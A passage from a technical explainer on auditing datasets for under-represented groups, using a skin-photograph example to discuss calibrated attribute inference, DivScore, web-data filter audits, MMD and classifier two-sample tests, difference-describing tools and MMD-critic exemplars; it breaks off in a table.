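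Lafargue and colleagues also test whether two groups, such as men and women, have the same mix of skin types or ages. The adjustment changed 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those became more tolerant. They acknowledge that this test accepts equality too readily, and explain that they did not want false alarms to discourage people from using it. That seems the wrong trade-off for an audit of scarce groups, because a few hours of hand labelling can clear up a false alarm, while nobody will look again at a shortage the test has missed.

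Medical images often lack several kinds of metadata at once. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPRA, which infers attributes such as age band, sex and image quality from the images. A separate classifier scores each attribute. CAPRA then adjusts the scores using a small set of images with recorded metadata, keeping each patient's images together so that it does not fit and check the adjustment on the same person. The adjustment lowers overconfident scores and accounts for how often each predicted category was wrong. CAPRA then gives a probability for each category instead of a single label. On retinal photographs from Brazil, most of the benefit came with metadata for only 2% to 5% of the data.

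Li and colleagues use these probabilities to find where a diagnostic model fails, and they don't report dataset shares. On the HAM 10000 skin images, performance differed most between parts of the body, by about 50 percentage points. They did not include skin tone among the attributes. They caution that the inferred attributes do not exactly match the real ones.

An auditor could adapt the idea by adding up the probabilities. In the skin example, each photograph labelled dark has a 41.5% chance of actually showing dark skin, and each of the others has a 0.65% chance. These probabilities add up to about 800 over all 20,000 photographs, which is the correct number showing dark skin.

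This works only if the calibration images have the same group share as the collection. If the auditor calibrated the same classifier on a set in which half the photographs showed dark skin, the two probabilities would be 94% and 14%, and the sum would be about 4,050. The estimated share would then be 20%, which happens to match the clinic's, so the audit would miss the shortage. The calibration set should therefore be a random sample of the collection. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the group share, so an auditor can estimate them from a balanced set, as long as the photographs within each group are similar to those in the collection.

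### Comparing the collection with a control set

In *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, Keswani and Celis (2021) estimate the balance of a collection without labelling any of its members. Their method, DivScore, compares the collection with a labelled control set, usually with equal numbers from two groups. The control examples are used to measure the collection, unlike exemplars, which someone chooses to summarise it for a reader.

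Keswani and Celis express balance as *d*, the share of one group minus the share of the other. When the groups are the same size, *d* is 0. For the skin dataset *d* is 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92, and for the clinic it is −0.60. The first group's share is (1 + *d*)/2.

Let *T*₀ be the dark-skinned half of the control set and *T*₁ the lighter-skinned half. The algorithm first finds three averages within the control set: *u*₀, the similarity between pairs of images in *T*₀; *u*₁, the same for *T*₁; and *l*, the similarity between pairs with one image from each half. It then finds the average similarity between the collection *S* and each half, and rescales the results:

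*s*₀ = (sim(*S*, *T*₀) − *l*) / (*u*₀ − *l*)

*s*₁ = (sim(*S*, *T*₁) − *l*) / (*u*₁ − *l*)

DivScore = *s*₀ − *s*₁.

To see why this estimates *d*, let *f* be the share of photographs in the collection that show dark skin. Those photographs should be about as similar to *T*₀ as its members are to each other, and the rest should have the lower, between-group similarity. The expected value of sim(*S*, *T*₀) is therefore *f* × *u*₀ + (1 − *f*) × *l*. Rescaling turns this into *f* and the similarity to *T*₁ into 1 − *f*. Their difference is 2*f* − 1, which equals *d*.

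For example, let *l* be 1.40 and both *u*₀ and *u*₁ be 1.48. A collection with 4% dark skin would have an average similarity of 1.4032 to *T*₀ and 1.4768 to *T*₁. These rescale to 0.04 and 0.96, so DivScore is −0.92.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors when the groups look alike. In this example, if chance raised the similarity to *T*₀ by 0.01, the estimated share would rise from 4% to about 10%. If the gap between same-group and different-group similarity were 0.35 instead of 0.08, the same error would add only 1.4 percentage points.

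The derivation assumes that the control photographs of each group come from the same distribution as the collection's photographs of that group, though the groups' shares may differ. Keswani and Celis give the example of auditing a collection of portraits with full-body pictures, which would break this assumption. In the skin data, the assumption would fail if the dark-skinned control photographs came from another hospital with a different camera, or mostly showed type V skin when the collection mostly showed type VI. DivScore would then measure these differences along with the difference in skin tone between the groups.

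Keswani and Celis prove that, if the assumption holds, the error in *d* has a probability of about 0.9 of being no more than

δ(μ_same + μ_diff) / (μ_same − μ_diff), where δ = √(6 ln(20|*S*|) / (|*T*| × min(μ_diff, γ))).

Here μ_same and μ_diff are the average similarities of two items from the same group and from different groups, γ is the gap between them, and |*S*| and |*T*| are the sizes of the collection and the control set. The size of the collection appears only inside a logarithm, so if the collection grew from 20,000 photographs to 2 million, the control set would need to grow by only about 36% to keep the same bound.

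The bound is too loose to guide a real audit. In one experiment with a control set of 50, the error bound was 5, although *d* always lies between −1 and 1. The bound shrinks with the square root of |*T*|, so cutting it to 0.1 would take 2,500 times as many labels, or 125,000. Keswani and Celis observed errors below 0.5, but even those could mean a share wrong by up to 25 percentage points. By comparison, the difference in *d* between the skin dataset and the clinic is only 0.32.

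### How DivScore performed

The experiment used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of 1,270 parliamentary portraits that Buolamwini and Gebru had collected. Keswani and Celis set aside 200 portraits, from which they chose control sets of 50. From the rest, they built collections of 500 in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%, and they repeated the whole process 100 times. They measured similarity with embeddings from a network trained to classify general web photographs.

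With randomly chosen control sets, DivScore tracked the balance of men and women closely. For skin tone it was right on average, but individual estimates varied widely. They varied more because the gap between same-group and different-group similarity was only 0.08 for skin tone, compared with 0.35 for sex. The network was not trained to recognize skin tone, and a portrait's embedding also reflects things like pose and background.

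Keswani and Celis developed "adaptive" control sets to widen the gap. They start with a larger labelled pool and score each image by its average similarity to its own group minus its average similarity to the other group. They then add images one by one, favouring high scores but penalising any image that closely resembles one already chosen. On PPB, this raised the gap to 0.96 for sex and 0.34 for skin tone, and the estimates became much less variable.

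The estimates also became biased, so their average over many repetitions no longer matched the true balance. Images chosen to distinguish the groups are not a random sample of them, which breaks the matching assumption. For skin tone, the method might choose the clearest examples of very dark and very light skin and leave out the intermediate tones. Keswani and Celis warn that a control set chosen to separate men from women could exclude transgender people, and they recommend reviewing these sets by hand.

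The CelebA test is closer to how an auditor might use the method. Keswani and Celis used about 20,000 images to estimate the balance of men and women among people with each of 29 attributes, such as glasses or a moustache. They used the same 50 control images for every attribute. The adaptive sets gave estimates close to the truth for almost all 29 attributes and had smaller errors than random sets, even though people with a particular attribute are not a random selection of men and women.

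In a third test, Keswani and Celis used Twitter posts in African American English and White English, with control sets of 50 posts and collections of 1,000. Estimates from both kinds of control set followed the true balance on average, and those from the adaptive sets usually had smaller errors. This was an easy test, because another model had supplied the dialect labels and they kept only posts it had assigned to one dialect with at least 99% probability, whereas ordinary collections contain many less clear-cut posts.

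When Keswani and Celis labelled a random sample of 50 from each PPB collection and counted, the errors were low for both sex and skin tone. For skin tone, they were lower than DivScore's errors with random control sets. An auditor with one collection should therefore label a random sample of it.

DivScore saves labels when there are more than ten collections to check. Its adaptive control set came from a labelled pool of 500, whereas fresh samples of 50 for each of the 29 CelebA attributes would have needed 1,450 labels. When photographs are added or removed, the auditor can update the score by adding or subtracting their similarities. This could help a hospital group monitor 30 clinics every month, provided that the clinics photographed skin in much the same way and someone occasionally checked the estimates against a hand count.

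### What filters remove from web data

Developers who gather training data from the web usually run automatic filters to discard material they consider poor. A filter can reduce a group's share of the data even if nobody intended it. To check for this, an auditor has to compare the group's share before and after filtering, often for dozens of groups and several filters. That would take many hand labels, so researchers mostly use inferred ones.

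In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied DataComp, a benchmark built from web images and their captions. Its standard filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI network that gives images and text comparable embeddings, to keep the 30% of pairs in which the image and caption match best. The researchers applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs, then ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a random subset of 100,000 images, about 11,000 of which contained exactly one face.

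Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. The filter kept female faces more often than male ones among people under 20, but kept male faces more often at older ages. It removed captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities more often than captions with other identity terms. It kept 48% of pairs with English text, and generally kept more from Western websites than from others.

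Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce often lost the most. The pattern did not hold for every group. When they inferred race with a second method, White was by far the largest category, but the filter kept images labelled Black at the highest rate and those labelled Asian at the lowest. They also note that some websites write captions more carefully than others, so a gap in these rates changes the dataset whatever its cause, but doesn't prove that the filter responds to the people in the pictures.

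Errors in inferred labels usually make such gaps look smaller. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of the lighter-skinned photographs in the skin dataset and 20% of the dark-skinned ones, and the auditor infers skin tone with the classifier described earlier. The filter would keep 25.9% of the photographs labelled dark and 29.9% of the others, so a true gap of 10 points would look like 4 points. This holds if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to what the filter removes. If blurred photographs were more likely both to be labelled dark and to be removed, the auditor could find a gap that doesn't exist.

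For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted the topics, occupations and places that the owners mentioned, rather than guessing the owners' race or gender, and tested ten text filters on another page from each site. Some filters score a page by its resemblance to a body of supposedly good writing. One of these, which used pages that Reddit users had linked to, was in effect selecting topics. Keeping only its top-scoring tenth of pages would retain 43% of game developers' pages, and removing only its lowest-scoring tenth would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages.

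Filters meant to keep only English also removed pages unevenly. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and the software mistook some English text with many foreign names for another language. Pages from Asia still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. Self-descriptions are more trustworthy than guesses, but they cover only people who have an "about" page and what those people choose to mention.

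Different filters can affect different groups. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares filters meant to remove harmful text. Filters that judged documents by their similarity to other documents removed between 11.2% and 44.6% of mentions of named people and other entities, and affected mentions of men the most. The classifier-based filters removed less than 1% of sentences.

For very rare groups, false positives can make the estimate unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. Their classifier found it in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in every collection except one restricted to educational text, where the share was lower. At such low shares, a classifier with 99.9% specificity can produce more false positives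 than true ones.

Three native speakers then checked 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had picked out of the C4 collection. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts with a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of musicians. Keeping only the most confident labels, the usual remedy for false positives, would have increased the share of false positives in this sample.

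Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove text labelled African American Language than text labelled White Mainstream English. They took these texts from a different collection and used only those whose label had a probability of at least 80%. If the labels were as unreliable there as in C4, part of the gap could come from lists of names and search terms, which a quality filter is supposed to remove. Comparing hand-checked texts in both varieties would show how much of the gap remains without mislabelled texts.

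A stricter confidence threshold can also distort group shares, even when most labels are right. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) inferred the gender and race or ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in a large collection of web images. Their classifiers were 97.2% accurate for gender and 87.4% for race or ethnicity, but the "correct" answers in these tests were largely labels that three other models agreed on. On 648 images that two people labelled by hand, the race classifier agreed with the people almost as well (0.64) as they agreed with each other (0.65), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the team kept only the classifier's more confident race labels, the share labelled White went up, presumably because its confidence was lower for everyone else.

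It is safer to hand-check random samples of both the items the classifier assigns to the group and those it doesn't. The native speakers in the study of African American Language saw only texts that the classifier had selected. Their answers show that many of those texts don't belong in the count, but they can't show how many genuine examples the classifier missed.

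## Comparing whole distributions

An auditor has to name a group before estimating its share. An auditor who doesn't know which groups to look for can instead compare the whole dataset with a sample from the reference population, and test whether both could be random draws from the same distribution. This test requires photographs from the clinic rather than its 20% figure, but nobody has to label them.

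Software that flags individual unusual images can't replace a comparison of distributions. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) notes that such software can't identify a change in the mix of subgroups. The skin dataset has too few photographs of dark skin, but a photograph of dark skin is not unusual in itself.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

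The best-known distance for this purpose is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, turned into a set of statistical tests. It starts from a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that scores how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²),

where *x* and *y* are the images' embeddings and ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between them. Identical embeddings score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

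Every kernel corresponds to a list of features for each image, possibly an infinitely long one. Multiplying two images' lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives their kernel score. The mean embedding of a dataset, written μ, is the average of these lists over all its images. The MMD is the distance between two datasets' mean embeddings:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = ‖μ(*P*) − μ(*Q*)‖.

Nobody has to write out the lists, because the squared distance depends only on average similarities. With *m* images *x* from one dataset and *n* images *y* from the other, the estimate is

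MMD² ≈ (1/*m*(*m* − 1)) Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + (1/*n*(*n* − 1)) Σ *k*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*) − (2/*mn*) Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*).

The first two sums leave out each image's similarity to itself. *The maximum mean discrepancy and Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gretton, 2019) explains the formula with pictures of dogs and fish. The squared MMD is the average similarity between dogs plus the average similarity between fish, minus twice the average similarity between a dog and a fish. If the skin photographs had an average similarity of 0.60 within the dataset, 0.58 within the clinic's sample and 0.585 between the two, the squared MMD would be 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.585 = 0.01, and the MMD would be 0.1.

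With some kernels, MMD can't detect certain differences between distributions. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has more extreme values. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

### The permutation test

An MMD calculated from samples is almost never exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large it could be by chance alone. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 photographs from the dataset and 1,000 from the clinic. In a permutation test, the auditor pools all 2,000, shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of 1,000 and recalculates the MMD. Each new set is a random mixture of both sources, so any difference between them is due to chance. The auditor repeats this several hundred times. If the real MMD is larger than 95% of the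 shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

According to *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), a test of this kind has exactly the chosen rate of false alarms. This holds only if the photographs are independent, so the auditor should use one photograph per patient or keep each patient's photographs together when shuffling.

A test that finds no difference may have missed one. Gretton and colleagues show that no test is guaranteed to detect every possible difference with a fixed number of examples. The auditor can detect a smaller shortage when the group's photographs look more different from the rest.

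### How large a shortage has to be

Suppose the dataset and the clinic's photographs differ only in the share showing dark skin. Let *a* be this share in the dataset and *b* the share at the clinic. Each mean embedding is then a weighted average of the same two parts:

μ(dataset) = *a* × μ(dark) + (1 − *a*) × μ(lighter)

μ(clinic) = *b* × μ(dark) + (1 − *b*) × μ(lighter).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

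μ(dataset) − μ(clinic) = (*a* − *b*) × (μ(dark) − μ(lighter)).

The length of the left side is the MMD between the two collections. On the right, the length of the last bracket is the MMD between photographs of dark skin and photographs of lighter skin. If we call this the separation, *D*, then

MMD = |*a* − *b*| × *D*.

In a special case from Gretton and colleagues' paper, the kernel equals 1 for two images of the same group and 0 otherwise, and the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in group shares. For 4% against 20%, that is 0.16² + 0.16² = 0.0512. The formula gives the same answer with *D* = √2, the largest separation possible for a kernel that runs from 0 to 1.

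Real embeddings separate the groups less cleanly. With *D* = 0.5, the squared MMD for the skin example is (0.16 × 0.5)² = 0.0064, and it falls to 0.000256 with *D* = 0.1.

These values have to stand out from sampling noise. Gretton and colleagues' bound implies that noise alone can contribute an average of up to 2/1,000 = 0.002 to the squared MMD if there are 1,000 images on each side, the kernel is at most 1 and the estimate includes each image's similarity to itself. The value for *D* = 0.5 is three times this bound, but the value for *D* = 0.1 is about an eighth of it.

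| Separation *D* | Squared MMD for 4% against 20% | Difference in shares that would give 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.000256 | 45 percentage points |
| 0.4 | 0.0041 | 11 points |
| 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9 points |
| 1.0 | 0.0256 | 4.5 points |

Leaving out the self-similarities, as in the formula given earlier, makes the noise average zero, but the estimate still varies from sample to sample. Its standard deviation is about 2.8 × *s*/*m*, where *m* is the number of images on each side and *s* is the typical size of the similarities after adjusting the kernel so that every image has an average similarity of zero. If *s* is 0.1 and *m* is 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.00028, so a true value of 0.000256 would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

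The smallest detectable MMD is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so an auditor whose embedding has a *D* of 0.1 instead of 0.5 needs about 25 times as many images to find the same shortage.

Keswani and Celis's portraits suggest realistic values of *D*, about 0.4 for skin tone and 0.84 for sex. These come from gaps of 0.08 and 0.35 between same-group and different-group similarity, since *D*² is twice the gap. If skin photographs gave similar values, 1,000 from each source would probably be enough to detect the shortage of dark skin.

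Under-representation is much harder to detect in small subgroups. Malignant lesions on dark skin make up 0.2% of the dataset. If they made up 1% of the clinic's photographs and nothing else differed, the squared MMD would be at most (0.008 × √2)² = 0.000128, even with perfect separation. Comparing only the malignant photographs would help, because the shares differ more there, but the auditor would need to know the clinic's diagnoses.

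### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess which collection each photograph came from. If the collections have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance on photographs it has not seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label every image by its source, with equal numbers from each.
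2. Shuffle the images and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

By chance alone, accuracy on *n* test images has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). If the auditor tests on 1,000 of the 2,000 photographs, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

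The classifier can detect a shortage without being very accurate, and high accuracy is often impossible. If the collections differ only in the share of dark skin, the best strategy is to guess "clinic" for dark skin and "dataset" for lighter skin. This is right for 20% of the clinic's photographs and 96% of the dataset's, an average of 58%. Whenever two collections differ only in one group's share, the accuracy can exceed 50% by at most half the difference in shares.

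Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. If the expected accuracy is 0.5 + ε, the power at the 5% level is

Φ((ε√*n* − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The table applies this to 1,000 test photographs. The classifier in the second row recognises skin tone poorly, taking 60% of dark skin and 40% of lighter skin for dark.

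| Difference between the collections | Expected accuracy | Chance of detecting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark skin, 4% against 20%, recognised perfectly | 58.0% | Over 99.9% |
| Dark skin, 4% against 20%, recognised poorly | 51.6% | 26% |
| Malignant lesions on dark skin, 0.2% against 1%, recognised perfectly | 50.4% | 8% |

The last figure is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Like the MMD, the classifier test misses small subgroups and groups that look much like the rest.

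If the classifier told the collections apart 95% of the time, well above the 58% limit, a difference of 16 points in the share of dark skin could not be the whole explanation. The auditor should then look for something that affects most of the photographs, such as the camera.

Neither test is better in every case. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, the classifier test found the difference every time and the MMD test 91% of the time. When they compared positive and negative facial expressions, both tests found the difference almost every time. For medical data, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* reports that classifier tests were consistently and considerably better than the alternatives. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses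 MMD partly because it requires no additional training, despite citing evidence that MMD tests detect shifts less accurately. An auditor can also use every photograph in the MMD test, whereas the classifier test needs some of them for training.

### How the embedding decides what is visible

Both methods usually work on embeddings, so they can detect only differences that the embeddings preserve. If a network gave a lesion the same embedding on dark skin as on light skin, *D* would be zero, and comparing more photographs would not reveal the shortage.

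*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of network can matter. It compares two networks' embeddings of the same chest X-rays from CheXpert. One was a foundation model (a general-purpose network that other developers can build on), which its makers had trained on over 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The other was an ordinary network trained on CheXpert to detect disease.

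Glocker and colleagues tested one feature at a time. For each feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the fraction of images below each value in the two groups and finds the largest difference. An embedding can contain hundreds of numbers, and running 1,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if the groups were identical. The researchers therefore reduced each embedding to its principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, tested the first four, and adjusted the results for the number of tests.

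One study used images from 3,000 patients, 1,000 each from the Asian, Black and White groups, and resampled the data to balance age and disease. It compared men with women and each pair of racial groups on each of the first three components, which mainly captured disease, for a total of 12 comparisons.

| Comparison | Foundation model: significant components | CheXpert network: significant components |
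| --- | --- | --- |
| Men and women | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Asian and Black patients | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| White and Asian patients | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Black and White patients | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The conclusion held with one image per patient. The patients were the same for both networks, so the different results must come from the networks.

Glocker and colleagues treat these differences as a warning about the foundation model. Disease detectors built on it did worse overall than the CheXpert network and had larger gaps between groups. Their scores for recognising X-rays with no abnormality were 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across groups, and their scores for detecting fluid around the lungs were 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The study can't show that the differences in the embeddings caused these gaps.

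For an audit, though, an embedding that separates men from women is an advantage. Someone comparing two X-ray collections with different shares of women would be more likely to notice the difference with the foundation model than with the first few components of the CheXpert network. That network's later components may still differ by sex, but nobody tested them.

Reducing embeddings to a few principal components is risky when the missing group is rare. If a group makes up a fraction *p* of the images, and its average embedding is a distance *d* from everyone else's, that difference adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the total variance. The multiplier *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a group that makes up half the data but only 0.038 for one that makes up 4%. The first few components may therefore reflect lighting or zoom and leave out skin tone. Testing features separately misses changes in how they combine.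 In the medical-image comparison that favoured classifier tests, multiple Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests had less power to detect most of the subgroup changes.

The kernel's width matters for a similar reason. If σ is very small, every photograph counts as dissimilar to every other, and if it is very large, they all count as alike. Either way, *D* shrinks towards zero. In Gretton's example of telling real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, a Gaussian kernel with a single tuned width detected the difference 57% of the time, and a kernel with separately tuned widths for different parts of the image detected it every time. An auditor who tunes a kernel should do so on photographs that the final test doesn't use, because otherwise the false-alarm rate will be too high.

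The auditor can check an embedding before relying on it by using a control set of, for example, 100 photographs of dark skin and 100 of lighter skin. Applying the sample formula to the two halves gives an estimate of *D*. Dividing the smallest detectable MMD by *D* then gives the smallest shortage the test could find. Both halves should come from the same cameras and hospitals, or the estimate of *D* will be too large. Because this check requires naming a group, it can't show whether the embedding would work for groups that nobody has thought of, which is another reason to try more than one network.

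### What a detected difference leaves open

Many different situations can produce the same MMD. If *D* is 0.5, a dataset with 4% dark skin and a dataset with 36% are both 0.08 away from a clinic with 20%. A dataset that is short of some other group by 8 percentage points is also 0.08 away if that group has a *D* of 1.

Differences in share can also partly cancel out. With several groups, the difference between the mean embeddings is the sum of each group's mean embedding multiplied by its difference in share. If a dataset had too many photographs of Fitzpatrick type V skin and too few of type VI, and the network gave the two types similar embeddings, the MMD would be close to zero.

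To find out what differs, the auditor can use the witness function. For any photograph *t*, it is

*f*(*t*) = average similarity of *t* to the dataset − average similarity of *t* to the clinic's photographs.

Photographs with the most negative values are more typical of the clinic. If dark skin is under-represented and nothing else differs, these photographs will be typical of dark skin, so looking at a few dozen should reveal which group is affected and whether it is under- or over-represented. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (Williamson and Henderson, 2020) takes a related approach, using MMD to choose exemplars that several datasets share. With a classifier test, the auditor can look at the photographs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the clinic.

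Differences between cameras or hospitals are a harder problem because they can hide a shortage of dark skin. Suppose the clinic uses a different camera, which moves the mean embedding by 0.3 in a direction unrelated to skin tone. If the shortage moves it by 0.08 at a right angle to that, the total shift is √(0.3² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.31, compared with 0.30 without the shortage. The test would find a highly significant difference in both cases, and the photographs with extreme witness values would mostly show the effect of the camera.

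If the dataset includes photographs from the clinic's camera, the auditor can compare just those photographs with the clinic's sample. If both collections include photographs from several cameras, the auditor can compare images from one camera at a time and, in the permutation test, shuffle images only with others from the same camera. If no camera appears in both collections, the auditor can't tell from the images alone how much of the difference comes from the patients.

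### Describing the difference in words

Looking through extreme photographs takes time, and people may disagree about what the photographs have in common. Since 2023, researchers have built tools that describe the difference between two sets of images in a short phrase. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, which works in two stages.

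In the first stage, VisDiff draws 20 images at random from each set. One model captions each image, and a language model uses the captions to propose phrases that fit the first set better than the second. VisDiff repeats this with new samples. In the second stage, CLIP scores how well each phrase matches every image in both sets. VisDiff ranks the phrases by how well these scores separate the sets and discards any whose scores do not differ between the sets by a statistically significant amount.

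Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on pairs of image sets with a known difference. In the main test, each pair came from web searches for two related phrases, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. GPT-4 marked VisDiff's answers, giving half a mark for a partial match, and its marks had a correlation of 0.80 with those of four people. On the hardest third of the pairs, VisDiff's top answer scored 61%, and the best of its top five scored 80%.

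VisDiff can also find differences that nobody was looking for. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set whose makers tried to collect images the same way as ImageNet's, but classifiers trained on ImageNet are 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. VisDiff's top phrase for the newer set was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues conjecture that the newer photographs, some from 2012 to 2014, reflect the growth of social media, but they did not test whether this explains the loss of accuracy.

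VisDiff performs much worse on medical images. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets with differences that radiologists had checked. VisDiff's top phrase scored 2%. Replacing its captioning and scoring models with ones trained on chest X-rays raised this to 29%. The full RadDiff system, which also uses the images directly, revises its proposals over several rounds and zooms in on relevant areas, reached 47% overall and 23% on the hardest pairs. VisDiff would presumably need similar adaptation for dermatology, so an auditor should not expect it to work as well on skin lesions as it does on web photos.

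RadDiff also shows that a description can be accurate without identifying a shortage. Shen and colleagues compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled as White or Asian. The phrases for White patients included abnormalities and medical devices, such as implanted ports for giving drugs, while seven of the top ten for Asian patients emphasised normal findings. The researchers interpret this as a sign of underdiagnosis in Asian patients. However, they had not balanced the groups by age or illness for this comparison, so the Asian patients may have been healthier.

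VisDiff's main weakness for an audit is in finding rare differences. In most of these tests, nearly every image in a set fits its description. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped images between the sets until the description fitted 70% of one and 30% of the other, the score for VisDiff's top phrase on the hard pairs fell from 63% to 49%. The two sets still differed by 40 percentage points, compared with 16 in the skin example.

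Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, tested rarer differences in street scenes, using newer models with downloadable weights. In sets built from the annotations of driving datasets, the top phrase from their better two-stage systems scored 56% to 60%. As they added images unrelated to the difference, accuracy held up until these made up about half of each set, then dropped quickly. No method was reliable for very rare differences. For comparison, 42 of the 784,444 labelled vehicles in one of these datasets are ambulances.

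In a simpler version, one model compares 100 images from each set and describes the difference directly. When the researchers shuffled the two sets completely, so that no real difference remained, this model still reported the original difference in 35% of cases. It had probably detected two kinds of image and wrongly assigned them to different sets. The two-stage systems mostly avoided this error because they check each phrase against all the images.

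The tools can still be useful on real data. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, and found support for all top eight phrases in labels or outside statistics. Five of the eight related to construction work, which was more common in the Singapore images. This suggests the phrases were sound, but it doesn't show how many differences the system missed.

In the skin example, a random sample of 20 photographs from the dataset would include none of dark skin 44% of the time, while 20 from the clinic would include about four. Even if malignant lesions on dark skin made up 1% of the clinic's photographs, a sample of 20 would include any only 18% of the time. The captions would also have to mention skin tone for the tools to detect the difference. These tools describe what is more common in the first set, so the auditor can look for what the dataset lacks by putting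 the clinic's photographs first. If "darker skin" came up, the auditor could check it quickly by labelling 200 random photographs from each collection.

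## Building a summary from exemplars

Tools that describe a difference in words can report only what the captions mention. An auditor can look at the photographs instead, but 20,000 are too many to study carefully, so they need a few dozen that represent the rest. These are exemplars, which some researchers call prototypes.

Averages and histograms often summarize a table of patient records well enough. They work badly for images, as Williamson and Henderson point out, because a reader learns very little about what the pictures show from the average brightness of each pixel. Averaging all 20,000 skin photographs would produce a blur. Histograms of single features also don't show how the features combine.

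### Random samples, k-medoids and MMD

The easiest way to get exemplars is to draw them at random. A random sample is the right choice for estimating a group's share, but it can summarize the dataset poorly. In a random sample of 50 skin photographs, about two would show dark skin, and 13% of such samples would include none. Some of the photographs might also be near-copies of each other.

K-medoids, a clustering method from 1987, chooses exemplars so that every photograph has one nearby. It looks for the *m* photographs *z* that minimise

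Σᵢ minⱼ *d*(*xᵢ*, *zⱼ*),

the total distance from each photograph *xᵢ* to its nearest exemplar. Each exemplar then represents the photographs closest to it. The number of exemplars a group gets depends on how varied its photographs are as well as how many there are. If the photographs of lighter skin came from dozens of cameras and those of dark skin from one, k-medoids would use most of its exemplars on the differences between cameras.

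Methods based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) choose exemplars whose mean embedding is as close as possible to the dataset's, so the share of exemplars showing a group tends to follow the group's share of the data. An auditor can read the resulting set, called a coreset, as a small version of the dataset.

### How MMD-critic chooses exemplars and criticisms

The best-known method of this kind is MMD-critic, from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016). It first selects typical examples, then selects "criticisms", which are photographs that those examples represent badly.

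For a set *S* of *m* exemplars from a dataset of *n* photographs, the score is

*J*(*S*) = (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *zⱼ*) − (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*).

The first sum raises the score when exemplars resemble the dataset, and the second lowers it when exemplars resemble each other. The score equals a constant minus the squared MMD between the exemplars and the dataset, so a higher score means a closer match.

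MMD-critic adds one exemplar at a time, always the one that raises the score most, because trying every possible set would take far too long. Suppose photograph A has an average similarity of 0.60 to the dataset, B has 0.59 and C has 0.50, and every photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself. A single exemplar scores twice its average similarity minus 1, so MMD-critic picks A first, with a score of 0.20. The second choice also depends on how similar each remaining photograph is to A.

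| Second exemplar | Average similarity to the dataset | Similarity to A | Score together with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
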